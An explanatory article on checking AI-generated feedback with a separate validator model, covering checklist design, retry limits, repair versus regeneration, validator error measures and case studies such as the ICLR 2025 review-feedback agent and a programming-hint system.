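# Checking AI-generated feedback with a validator model: checklists, retry limits and escalation to human review

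## What is a compliance check on generated feedback?

A compliance check is a test that AI-generated feedback must pass before anyone uses it. One language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes a comment on somebody's work, and a second model checks the comment against a list of criteria. If the comment meets all of them, the system releases it. If not, the system produces another version. If no version passes after a set number of tries, the system withholds the comment, discards it or hands it to a person.

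Most of the research concerns comments on student work. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From First Draft to Final Insight*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on quiz answers from a graduate course in e-learning design, and several groups have studied feedback on beginners' Python programs. Models also write notes to peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers for a conference or journal. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, which ran at the AI conference ICLR 2025, in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

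Developers also use generated feedback as training data. They have models write critiques of other models' answers and then train on those critiques, so a bad critique can make the next model worse without anyone reading it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter for such critiques. A strong model uses the critique to revise its answer. The critique is kept only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. The rubric check is needed because a strong model can reach the right answer despite a vague critique.

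Generated feedback is worth checking because many first drafts are faulty, though the share depends a good deal on what counts as a fault. In the study by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4o's first drafts judged the student's answer correctly in 82% to 93% of cases, depending on the prompt. But only 1% to 63% of first drafts met all four of the team's other criteria, which were to criticise, name strengths, give usable advice and encourage students to take charge of their own learning. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had experts label the feedback that six models wrote on 366 incorrect Python programs, and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones presumably make fewer plain errors.

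Students can't reliably catch the rest. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that students struggled to tell correct feedback on code from incorrect feedback unless both the code and the comment were simple. Experts can tell the difference, but they are slow. Labelling the output of five models for *Beyond Consensus* took an estimated 200 person-hours. These limits make a second model appealing as the checker.

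### The loop, step by step

The generator is the model that writes the first draft. A refiner, often the same model under a different prompt, rewrites that draft. The validator reads the result alongside the checklist, answers yes or no to each criterion, and gives a reason for every no. Feedback with a yes on every line goes out. Otherwise the loop retries, up to a limit, and whatever still fails at the limit goes to a person for a decision, which is escalation. In pseudocode:

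```
feedback = refine(generate(task, student_work))

for attempt in 1 .. max_attempts:
    verdicts, reasons = validate(feedback, task, student_work, checklist)
    if every verdict is "yes":
        return feedback
    if attempt < max_attempts:
        feedback = retry(feedback, reasons)

escalate(feedback, reasons)
```

Many systems skip the refinement on the first line and send the raw draft to the validator. Refinement is worthwhile when the generator has a known, recurring weakness. For example, *DeepCritic* (2025) produces critiques of mathematical solutions as training data. Models tended to critique each step too briefly, so the pipeline adds a second, deeper critique that builds on the first.

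The limit often causes confusion because some systems count attempts and others count retries, so a limit of three can mean three attempts or four. Here an attempt is one generation plus one check, so two attempts allow one retry. *ToolLoop* (2026), a pipeline for synthetic examples of software tool use, allows up to three retries after the first generation, or four attempts in total. It then discards the sample instead of escalating it.

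### A worked example

Suppose the exercise is to write a function that returns how many scores in a list are 50 or higher. A student submits this:

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    passes = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > 50:
            passes = passes + 1
    return passes
```

The comparison on line 4 leaves out a score of exactly 50. For the list `[50, 72, 31]` the function returns 1, and the right answer is 2. The generator drafts this comment:

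> On line 4, change `s > 50` to `s >= 50`. Your function will then pass every test.

It is correct, short and clear, and it does the student's exercise for them. The validator checks it against five criteria:

| Checklist item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifies an error that is really in the code | Yes | |
| 2. States nothing false about the code | Yes | |
| 3. Points to a particular line, value or test case | Yes | |
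| 4. Does not give the corrected code, in symbols or in words | **No** | The comment contains the corrected condition, `s >= 50`. Remove it and direct the student to a case that exposes the error. |
| 5. Gives the student something to do next | Yes | |

One no is enough, so the comment fails. The refiner receives the draft and the reason, and writes:

> Run your function on `[50, 72, 31]` and count the passes yourself. Which score does line 4 handle differently from what the exercise requires?

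This version passes all five items.

The checklist combines criteria from real studies. Items 1 and 2 resemble those in *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024), where GPT-4 judged, yes or no, whether a comment on student code mentioned at least one actual issue and whether it avoided non-existent ones. Item 4 comes from *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023), which required that a hint leave the student some reasoning to do. Item 5 matches the "actionable" criterion in Cao and colleagues' rubric.

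Item 3 guards against what may be the more common failure. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 442 comments on student programs. Where the comments fell short they were mostly vague, with general debugging advice and no link to the student's own code, and not one revealed a solution. Giving the answer away is an easy fault to illustrate, then, but nobody should assume it is the usual one. (The grader was itself a model, so its labels carry their own errors.)

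### Repair and regeneration

The retry in the example is a repair: the refiner sees the failed draft and the reason for the failure. The alternative is regeneration, in which the system throws the draft away and the generator starts afresh, with no information about what went wrong. In the pseudocode, the difference lies entirely inside `retry`:

```
repair:        refine(feedback, reasons)
regeneration:  refine(generate(task, student_work))
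```

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in a survey of reasoning in AI agents. Independent retries suit tasks with a reliable test that is easy to run, such as running a program against its unit tests, because only one sample has to be correct. But a bare failure signal doesn't identify what went wrong. Regenerating the comment on `count_passes` might well produce another comment containing `s >= 50`, since the generator has no information that this was the problem.

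Nowicki and Bhat (2026) published a log in *Outcomes* that shows how a repair works in practice. A model wrote a research brief on the economics of electric-car charging, and one criterion required a charging company's net loss, with a citation to the company's annual or quarterly report. The first draft cited a news article, so the validator rejected it and gave the reason. The writer then cited a document from the US securities regulator's website, but it was a press release the company had filed there, and the validator rejected the brief again. The third version cited the annual report and passed. Independent retries, which don't use the validator's reasons, would probably have succeeded only by luck.

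The literature uses terms loosely. Cao and colleagues call their second step "re-generation", but it is a repair, because the model receives its earlier comment along with suggestions for changing it. *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models improve their own answers, includes a setting that falls between regeneration and repair, in which the model sees its previous answer but not the checklist items it failed. In another setting, the model also learns which items those were.

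### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

A compliance check determines whether one piece of feedback meets all the stated conditions. This is narrower than most of what people mean by having one model judge another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judges that choose the better of two answers and judges that score a single answer, in either case with or without a reference solution. A compliance check neither compares answers nor scores them.

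The draft comment on `count_passes` would probably win a comparison with a vague comment such as "check your logic". It would probably also score well on a rating scale. Spring AI's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide for software developers, has a judge rate answers from 1 to 4, with 4 for a relevant, direct and detailed answer that covers everything in the question. The draft fits that description, so a check will reject it only if a criterion forbids giving away the fix.

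A score becomes a pass/fail verdict once someone sets a pass mark, as Spring AI's sample program does at 4. But a score of 3 does not show which condition failed, so the refiner depends on whatever explanation comes with it. A comparison is harder to turn into a verdict, because the better of two comments can still be wrong. Jain and colleagues chose valid/invalid labels over rankings for that reason.

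Developers should also check what a tool's output means before they build a loop on it. The documentation for NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.eval.check* lists an "LLM Judge compliance checker" whose true-or-false result shows whether the check changed anything in the records, not whether the output complied.

### Counting a validator's mistakes

A validator can approve invalid feedback or reject valid feedback, and measuring either error requires a standard outside the validator. From here on, "valid feedback" means feedback that qualified people judge to meet the criteria, regardless of the validator's result.

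The validator makes a true acceptance when it passes the repaired comment on `count_passes`, and a true rejection when it fails the original draft. It would make a false acceptance if it passed a comment wrongly claiming that the loop skips the last score. It would make a false rejection if it failed the repaired comment, perhaps because it treated the mention of line 4 as giving the answer away.

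In an invented example, people judge 180 of 200 comments valid. Jain and colleagues found that real validators are lopsided in the same direction.

| | Validator passes | Validator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Invalid | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The measures differ mainly in which total goes on the bottom of the fraction:

| Measure | Meaning | From the counts |
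|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate, *t* | Share of valid feedback that passes | 171 / 180 = 95% |
| False rejection rate, 1 − *t* | Share of valid feedback that fails | 9 / 180 = 5% |
| False acceptance rate, *f* | Share of invalid feedback that passes | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Precision of acceptance | Share of passed feedback that is valid | 171 / 186 = 92% |

Precision of acceptance is what the student experiences, since students only see what passes. Here it looks healthy at 92%, even though the validator let through three quarters of the bad comments. The reason is that 90% of the comments were valid to begin with. If *g* is the share of valid feedback before the check, then

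precision of acceptance = *g* × *t* / (*g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *f*).

If the same validator checks 200 comments from a weaker generator, and only half of them are valid, it passes 95 good comments and 75 bad ones, so its precision falls to 56%.

A validator can also achieve high precision by passing very little feedback. Phung and colleagues therefore report precision together with coverage, the share of cases in which the student gets any feedback. Their system reached a precision of about 95% with coverage above 70%. *Beyond Consensus* uses "precision" to mean the share of a generator's unchecked feedback that is valid, which is *g* in the formula above.

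The remaining measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. In the example, the validator and the people agree on 171 + 5 = 176 of the 200 comments, or 88%. A validator that passed every comment without checking it would agree with them more often, on all 180 valid comments, or 90% of the total.

Kappa deals with this by working out how much agreement would arise if the validator handed out its 186 passes and 14 fails at random:

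| Expected by chance | Validator passes | Validator fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 167.4 | 12.6 |
| Invalid | 18.6 | 1.4 |

Chance alone gives 167.4 + 1.4 = 168.8 agreements, or 84.4%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.88 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) ≈ 0.23.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score the pass-everything validator gets. Researchers also use kappa to test whether people agree with each other, because the people's labels define what counts as valid. In the study by Cao and colleagues, two research assistants practiced with the rubric for four rounds and then reached kappas between 0.75 and 0.96 on a shared sample.

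### Where the loop came from

The retry half of the loop comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The same model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. This improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

On the task of reversing a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. The method gained almost nothing on mathematics because the model rarely noticed its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's criticism amounted to "everything looks good". The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, which is an early argument for keeping the validator separate from the generator.

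A few months later, Zheng and colleagues named the judging half LLM-as-a-judge (LLM is short for large language model), while noting that they and others had already tried it. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure measures agreement about which answer people prefer, so it is weak evidence that a model can tell when feedback fails a criterion, though writers still cite it in support of model judges in general.

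By October 2023, Phung and colleagues had combined generation, validation and retries in a system that gives hints on student code. Their validator was a simulated student, played by the weaker model GPT-3.5, rather than a checklist. It tried to fix the program ten times with the tutor model's explanation and ten times without it, and the hint passed only if the explanation helped enough. If the hint failed, the system started over, for up to three attempts in all. The team suggested that a human tutor could take over after the third failure.

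Software frameworks now have this loop built in. PraisonAI lets a developer write the criteria in plain language, set a maximum number of retries and choose whether the model receives the reason for a failure. In May 2026 Anthropic added a version to its platform for AI agents, which it announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). A separate grader checks the agent's work against a rubric without access to the agent's reasoning, and returns its reasons so the agent can revise. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop runs for three iterations by default and twenty at most. When the session reaches the limit, it reports this and stops. Spring AI's sample program logs a warning and returns the last answer even though it failed the check. Neither system brings in a person unless the developer builds that step.

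## What have working pipelines done with feedback that fails?

Some working pipelines withhold or discard feedback that still fails at the retry limit. Others replace it with safer feedback, rewrite all feedback once with no final check, or keep retrying until a version passes. People have labelled and audited the output of several of these systems, but none of the pipelines described here routinely sent cases that had run out of attempts to a person.

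### Withholding feedback after two attempts

The AI conference ICLR received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and assigned about four reviewers to each. Zou, in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, linked inconsistent reviews to the 61% growth in submissions in a year. The conference therefore tried out Review Feedback Agent, built by Thakkar and colleagues, which read each new review alongside the paper and suggested improvements to the reviewer. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

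Each review went through five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024:

1. One "actor" read the paper and the review and drafted a list of comments.
2. A second actor did the same independently, to give more variety.
3. An aggregator merged the two lists and kept the better version of any duplicate.
4. A critic checked quotations and factual claims against the paper, corrected or removed errors, and cut nitpicks.
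5. A formatter paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review it addressed.

The result then had to pass four "reliability tests", which the team ran with language models. The feedback had to contain a suggestion and not just praise, address the reviewer rather than the paper's authors, add something to what the reviewer had already written, and follow the required format. If it failed any test, the system regenerated it by running all five calls again. After a second failure, the system posted nothing.

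None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. The critic was responsible for accuracy, but it edited the draft instead of passing or failing it, and no later step checked for factual errors it missed. The team reduced this risk through the prompts, which let an actor suggest that the paper already answered a question only if the actor was certain and could quote the passage. As a result, the agent made few comments of that kind.

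The team selected 22,467 reviews at random to go through the system:

| Outcome | Reviews | Share of selected reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer received feedback | 18,946 | 84.3% |
| Review needed no feedback | 2,692 | 12.0% |
| Feedback failed the tests twice | 829 | 3.7% |

About 16% of the selected reviews received no feedback. The paper reports less than 8%, but that figure is correct only as a share of all 44,831 reviews at the conference, half of which were never selected.

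These counts cover only the result after both attempts, so it is unclear how much the retry helped. About 4% of the reviews with feedback to test failed twice. If the two attempts were independent, about 20% failed the first time, since 20% of 20% is 4%. If some reviews were harder than others, the first failure rate was lower and fewer reviews passed on the retry.

The system took about a minute per review and cost about 50 cents, or roughly $11,000 for the whole trial. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first leaves out reviews that were already good enough to need no feedback. But even if none of the selected reviewers who received no feedback made a change, the rate across all selected reviews would still be 22%.

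The changes were modest on average. Being selected for feedback made a review about 14 words longer and authors' replies about 6% longer, but made no significant difference to whether papers were accepted. Reviewers adopted roughly one in six of the 69,836 suggestions, according to a Claude model that compared the old and new versions. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 pairs. The team had drawn those pairs from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure reflects the system's best cases.

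### How good were the tests?

The evidence for the tests themselves is much weaker. The team wrote up to five example cases for each test and adjusted the test's prompt until it got every case right, so a perfect score on those cases doesn't show how well the test works on others. Even if a test got five new cases right, its error rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

The team also took 50 poor reviews from the previous year's conference and adjusted the agent's prompts until all of its feedback passed. This is a sensible way to remove obvious faults, but it also fits the generator to the validator, which makes a high pass rate weaker evidence of quality. Thakkar and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate, which would have required people to judge a sample of feedback against the same four criteria.

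One of the team's published examples suggests that the rate wasn't zero. A reviewer had asked how standard two of a paper's assumptions were, and wanted more justification, such as other papers that rely on similar ones. The agent praised the question and told the reviewer to ask for examples of other work with similar assumptions. It also proposed asking how the assumptions compared with the usual ones, so a lenient judge could find something new in the agent's feedback. But that feedback closely resembles the team's example of feedback that should fail for restating the review.

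*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers who had used the tool. All the feedback they saw had passed the tests. On a seven-point scale, they rated it slightly above neutral for relevance (4.5) and about neutral for being constructive (3.9). Fourteen (27.5%) agreed that the AI had provided inappropriate feedback. Some who left their reviews unchanged found the suggestions redundant or concerned only with wording.

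This doesn't give us a false acceptance rate. The reviewers were volunteers, and 57% of them said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the full trial. The four criteria also didn't include "inappropriate." Still, the tests probably left out things that mattered to reviewers, and a validator can't catch a fault that isn't on its checklist.

### Withholding hints, with the precision measured

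The 2023 programming-hint system of Phung and colleagues also withheld hints that failed validation, and the team did have people label the output. The system is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 as the tutor and GPT-3.5 as the simulated student, but few later studies of feedback report the drawbacks of using a validator so clearly.

Let *a* be how many of GPT-3.5's ten tries at fixing the program succeeded with the tutor's explanation, and *b* how many of ten succeeded without it. The hint passed if

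*a* ≥ *b*, and either *a* ≥ 5 or *a* ≥ *b* + 3.

The first condition rejects explanations that make the task harder. The second rejects explanations that lead to no successes, which would otherwise pass whenever the simulated student also failed without them.

For a program that was meant to detect palindromes, GPT-3.5 succeeded six times with the explanation and twice without, so the hint passed. For a program that merged two strings, the tutor misdiagnosed the bug on all three attempts. GPT-3.5 succeeded eight, six and five times without the explanations and never with them, so the system withheld the hint. (The prompt told the simulated student to stop if anything in the explanation was wrong or too confusing. Some of those zeros may therefore be refusals and not failed repairs.)

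The validator tested a longer explanation, while the real student would see only the one-sentence hint based on it. Testing the explanation worked better overall than testing the hint, because a detailed explanation has more effect on whether the repair succeeds. But it doesn't check whether the hint gives too much away, which can happen even when the explanation is correct and useful.

Two human tutors judged the results on 79 programs from three sets of exercises. Each cell below gives the precision, followed by the coverage (the share of programs for which the student would get a hint):

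| Set-up | Basic algorithms (25 programs) | Text patterns (24) | Data analysis (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 82% / 100% | 92% / 100% | 93% / 100% |
| Validator, one attempt | 92% / 48% | 96% / 58% | 94% / 60% |
| Validator, up to three attempts | 95% / 76% | 98% / 88% | 96% / 73% |
| Three attempts, GPT-4 as the simulated student | 85% / 92% | 94% / 96% | 93% / 97% |
| Hints from human tutors | 92% / 100% | 92% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

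A single attempt would have left 35 of the 79 students without feedback, and allowing three attempts reduced that number to 17. Precision didn't drop in any of the sets, although they contained so few programs that a single hint can shift it by several points.

The validator's value depended on how many hints were bad to begin with. On the basic algorithms, it removed three or four bad hints and two or three good ones. On the data analysis exercises, where 93% of unchecked hints were good, it removed about one bad hint and about seven good ones. A teacher might reasonably switch it off for the data analysis exercises.

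Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4 as the simulated student made the validator worse. Coverage rose, but precision on the basic algorithms fell from 95% to 85%. GPT-4 tended to fix the program even when the explanation was wrong, so a successful fix was no longer evidence that the explanation was good. Anyone reusing this design today would probably have to deliberately choose a weak model as the simulated student.

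Phung and colleagues thought a human tutor could take over the 17 programs that were left without a hint. These were 22% of the total, which would be a considerable workload in a large course. The team didn't test the handover, so nobody knows how long tutors would have spent on those cases or whether they would have found them unusually hard.

### Rewriting everything once

Cao and colleagues use a pipeline they call "generation, evaluation and regeneration" for feedback on coursework. GPT-4o evaluates each draft against a rubric, a program turns the evaluation into suggestions, and GPT-4o rewrites the draft once. The pipeline has no pass mark or retry limit, and the rewrite is the final version even if it still has faults.

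The team used 208 student responses, 152 to multiple-choice questions and 56 to one open question. They generated feedback on each response in six ways. The prompt contained either no theory of feedback, a theory centred on passing on knowledge, or a theory centred on the learner. With each prompt, the model either answered directly or first retrieved course slides and reasoned step by step. Two trained research assistants coded all 1,248 drafts.

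That tests the validator unusually directly, because GPT-4o scored the same drafts. The table shows the four components the team wanted in every piece of feedback. The middle column averages the six methods.

| Component | First drafts that had it, according to the coders | GPT-4o's agreement with the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the work | 52% | 86% |
| Names strengths | 67% | 97% |
| Gives usable advice | 95% | 98% |
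| Encourages students to take charge of their learning | 81% | 89% |

GPT-4o agreed with the coders on 98% of the verdicts about usable advice, its highest figure, but a validator that always answered yes would have agreed on 95%. Its 97% on strengths is much stronger evidence, since always answering yes would have scored 67%. GPT-4o did worst on qualities that the team rated from 1 to 3, matching the coders on 75% of ratings for how usable the comments were to the learner and 71% for whether they promoted independence.

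After one rewrite, the share of feedback with all four components rose from 27.72% to 98.49%. The rewrites' judgments of the student's answer were also correct more often, in 95% to 98% of cases depending on the method. The rewrites were all similar in length, at just under 100 words, even where the first drafts had averaged 174.

However, people scored the first round on their own, while in the second GPT-4o did the scoring and the assistants checked its results. GPT-4o had also written the drafts, evaluated them and produced the rewrites, so the rewrites were tailored to its own interpretation of the rubric. The assistants may well have corrected its worst mistakes, but Cao and colleagues don't report how many verdicts the assistants changed, and it is easier to agree with an existing verdict than to reach one independently.

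A rise of 71 percentage points is too large to be an artefact of the scoring, so the rewrites must have added many of the missing components. This isn't surprising, since the suggestions named them. The final score of 98.49% is less certain. In the first round, GPT-4o disagreed with the coders on 14% of verdicts about criticism and 11% of those about encouraging students to take charge, so its scoring isn't accurate enough to support such a precise figure.

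Some faults remained after the rewrite, and the pipeline had no step for dealing with them. About 46 of the 1,248 final versions were still wrong about whether the student was right. The system had retrieved the wrong slides for about 6% of responses, and the rewrite used the same slides again. Cao and colleagues also describe the feedback as formulaic, because it often treated complete answers as incomplete. Such feedback can mislead the student even when it contains all four components.

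### Discarding, replacing and retrying without a limit

Pipelines that generate training or test data can more easily discard a failed sample and make another, because no student is waiting for it. *ToolLoop* does this when it generates examples of software tool use. It chooses the tools, writes a user request that would need them, and then writes the tool calls. At each of these three stages, a language model checks the meaning and ordinary code checks the format. Each stage allows up to three retries.

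On each retry, the generator repairs the failed output, using a prompt that includes that output and the problems found so far. In the first stage, at least, the prompt also requires the generator to assume that the validator is right unless the criticism contradicts verifiable facts and the generator can supply specific proof. Few pipelines allow for the validator rejecting something valid.

*ToolLoop* kept 11,024 samples and discarded 280 (2.5%). The second stage caused the most trouble, with 18% of the kept samples needing at least one retry there. Of the discarded samples, 192 had repeatedly failed the model's check of meaning, 83 had failed the coded rules and 5 had failed both. The developers take this as a sign that the discarded samples mostly had deep inconsistencies. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the validator kept rejecting valid samples. In a separate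 check of 100 random samples, people agreed with the validator on 94. That is reassuring about ordinary cases but is little evidence about whether the 280 were discarded correctly.

Discarding failures has a less visible drawback. Difficult samples fail more often, so more of them disappear from the data. *ToolLoop* tested this by training the same small model on different versions of the data. The model scored 82.1% on a tool-use benchmark before training and 80.0% after training on unchecked data. When the pipeline discarded failures without trying to repair them, the model scored 82.6%, barely better than before training. With repair, it scored 86.4%.

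*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns an existing mathematics problem into a small program that can produce new versions of it along with the answers. GPT-5 writes the program and revises it whenever a check fails, with up to 20 proposals per problem. If all 20 fail, the system restates the original problem, which adds nothing new but is safe because the original answer is known to be correct. All 1,319 problems from a grade-school test passed on the first proposal. In a hard competition set of 100 problems, 63 passed on the first proposal, 26 passed on a later one, and 11 needed the fallback.

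The same system writes harder versions of problems, which have no known answer. For each one, a GPT-5 judge is given five proposed answers, two from the program and three deliberately altered, and the item passes if the judge classifies at least four correctly. On 50 calibration items, this rule let through one bad item and rejected three good ones. A stricter rule, requiring all five to be classified correctly, let through no bad items but rejected fourteen good ones.

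Experts with doctorates in technical subjects then solved the 2,299 problems that had passed and initially accepted 1,733 of them. This put the judge's precision at 75%, lower than the calibration had suggested, partly because the judge tested only the answers, while the experts also rejected ambiguous wording and problems that had become trivial. A further round of repair and review, prompted by their objections, recovered 454 of the 566 rejected problems, and the other 112 were left out.

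*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer-service conversations to test how well models detect broken rules. Several judge models voted on whether each of the agent's replies followed its instructions. The system used the judges' reasons to regenerate a rejected reply until a majority passed it, and the paper stated no retry limit for this step. It did limit the search for hard-to-spot rule violations to three rounds and the repair of overlapping or conflicting guidelines to ten, after which the system kept the repair round with the highest pass rate.

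A retry loop without a limit needs no rule for handling failed replies, because it runs until the validator accepts one. But if the generator can't produce a valid reply, the loop can end only when the validator accepts an invalid one by mistake. This would matter in *COMPLIBENCH*, because the benchmark's answer key depends on every reply having done what its instructions required.

### Where people came in

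| Pipeline | Checks | Attempts allowed | Fate of failures | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review feedback (Thakkar and colleagues) | Four tests run by language models | 2, by regeneration | Nothing posted (829 reviews) | Wrote the test cases; reviewers decided whether to use the feedback |
| Programming hints (Phung and colleagues) | Simulated student tries to fix the program | 3, by regeneration | Hint withheld (17 of 79 programs) | Labelled the hints for the study; takeover by a tutor proposed but not tested |
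| Course feedback (Cao and colleagues) | Rubric applied by GPT-4o | 1 draft and 1 repair, for every draft | Kept, with no final pass or fail | Coded the first round; checked GPT-4o's scores in the second |
| Tool-use examples (*ToolLoop*) | Model judge, coded rules and a syntax check | 4 per stage, by repair | Discarded (280 samples) | Checked the validator on 100 samples |
| New versions of maths problems (Cheng and colleagues) | Running the code, matching the known answer, and model checks | 20, by repair | Original problem restated (11 of 100 in the hardest set) | Audited all 220 competition-level items |
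| Simulated conversations (Yang and colleagues) | Majority vote of several model judges | No stated limit, by repair | None: the loop runs until a pass | Not described for this step |

The nearest thing to escalation in the table is the expert review of the 11 problems that Cheng and colleagues' system couldn't convert. Experts accepted all 11, but they were reviewing the restated originals as part of an audit of every competition-level item, and no one asked them to rescue the failed attempts. As far as the published accounts show, none of the six pipelines sent a case that had run out of retries to a person for a decision.

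ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process does not mention the feedback agent, although the agent's code is public. ICLR has since escalated reviews to people for a different purpose, which is to deal with reviews that appear to be written by AI. The organisers ran two detectors of AI-written text over the conference's roughly 76,000 reviews. When both detectors marked a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers notified the area chair, the senior researcher in charge of that paper, who considered this when judging the review's quality.

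ICLR used an automated checker to flag references to papers that might not exist, but it raised many false alarms, for instance over foreign titles that authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore looked at the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked them all by hand. At least three people saw each affected paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal. Flagged references went straight to human review, with no retries. ICLR doesn't give the number of papers involved.

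In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a 2026 experiment at ICML, another large AI conference. They randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy of limited use. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway.

Escalation might have been feasible at ICLR 2025, which had 829 failures over four weeks, or about 30 a day across the whole conference. But it would have been harder than that average suggests, because most reviewers submitted in the last few days before the deadline, and the failures would have reached people at around the same time.

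## How should the checklist be written, and what must the validator see?

A usable checklist criterion concerns something a reader can point to. Instructors often ask for feedback that is "constructive", but that doesn't work as a checklist item, because two careful readers can disagree about whether feedback is constructive and neither can show that the other is wrong.

In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge summaries of patient records. Their first design asked how satisfied the reader was with the summary overall, but they dropped that criterion because they couldn't explain to a model how to interpret it. The radiologists in the study also disagreed about what a summary should include. Those who worked with cancer patients wanted details of earlier treatment, which would be clutter for someone reading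 routine screening scans.

One way to find checklist criteria is to collect the reasons experts give for rejecting examples. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide for software developers, recommends that one subject expert mark examples as pass or fail and write down why, starting with about 30 and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. The guide puts these reasons into the judge's prompt as examples, but they are also a good source of criteria, as are instructors' edits to generated feedback.

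For comments on a program like `count_passes`, the result might look like this:

| Vague aim | Yes-or-no criterion | Evidence the validator must quote |
|---|---|---|
| Be constructive | Does the comment give the student something to do next? | The sentence that gives the instruction |
| Be specific | Does it point to a particular line, value or test case? | The reference, and the code it refers to |
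| Be accurate | Is everything it states about the code true? | Each claim, with the line that confirms or contradicts it |
| Don't do the student's work | Does it leave the student to work out the fix? | If the answer is no, the words that give the fix away |

The quotations let a person check a verdict quickly. A quotation can only prove that something is present, so the last criterion requires one only when the comment fails.

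Each checklist item should test one thing. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that grades answers with a rubric, requires each item to be clear, measurable, limited to one aspect and independent of the others. The item "Points to a line and suggests a next step" breaks this rule because a "no" doesn't show the refiner which half is missing.

Some criteria don't always apply. "Identifies an error in the code" makes no sense if the program is correct, and a validator that can only answer yes or no will push the refiner to invent an error. This may partly explain why Cao and colleagues' feedback often treated complete answers as incomplete, since their rubric required criticism in every comment. Allowing "not applicable" as an answer, and counting it as a pass, avoids the problem.

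### Testing the wording

Yes-or-no criteria tend to produce better agreement with people than graded ones. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, three model judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 for agreement with people when the judges had two options, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. These are macro F1 scores, which average performance over the possible answers. Part of the gap arises because three options leave more room to disagree.

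Lengthening the scale can also change how a judge rates the same work. One of Borisov and colleagues' judges rated the completeness of the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, though it named the same omissions each time. Describing every point on the scale didn't help any of the six judges overall, and made several of them less consistent with the radiologists.

An easy first test is to run the checklist on work that everyone agrees is good. *RefineBench* did this for its 1,000 problems, which have an average of 9.9 checklist items each. Language models drafted most of the items from a reference answer, and the researchers revised them. GPT-4.1 then checked each reference answer against its own list, and the researchers removed the 1.1% of items that the answers failed. Experts with doctorates later judged 821 of 854 sampled items appropriate. Running the checklist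 on good work reveals criteria that wrongly reject it, but not criteria that accept everything.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges apply rubrics for summaries, medical conversations and dialogue. A model acting as editor then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On summaries, this increased agreement between the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. A checklist that looks clearer therefore still needs to be tested against human labels.

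Adding examples to a criterion can help, but the effect depends on the model. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, asked AI judges about each essay criterion separately, with and without extra context and three sample essays. On one set of essays, these additions raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings of organisation from 0.50 to 0.54 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.53.

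### What ordinary code can check

Code should handle anything it can decide exactly, such as length, required fields, banned phrases and whether a line number exists. It's cheap, and it gives the same answer every time. It can also check that a quotation really comes from the student's work:

```python
def quote_exists(quote, source):
    quote = " ".join(quote.split())
    source = " ".join(source.split())
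    return quote != "" and quote in source
```

The function ignores differences in spacing and rejects an empty quotation, which Python would otherwise find in any text. It doesn't check whether the quotation supports the claim, so a model or a person still has to do that.

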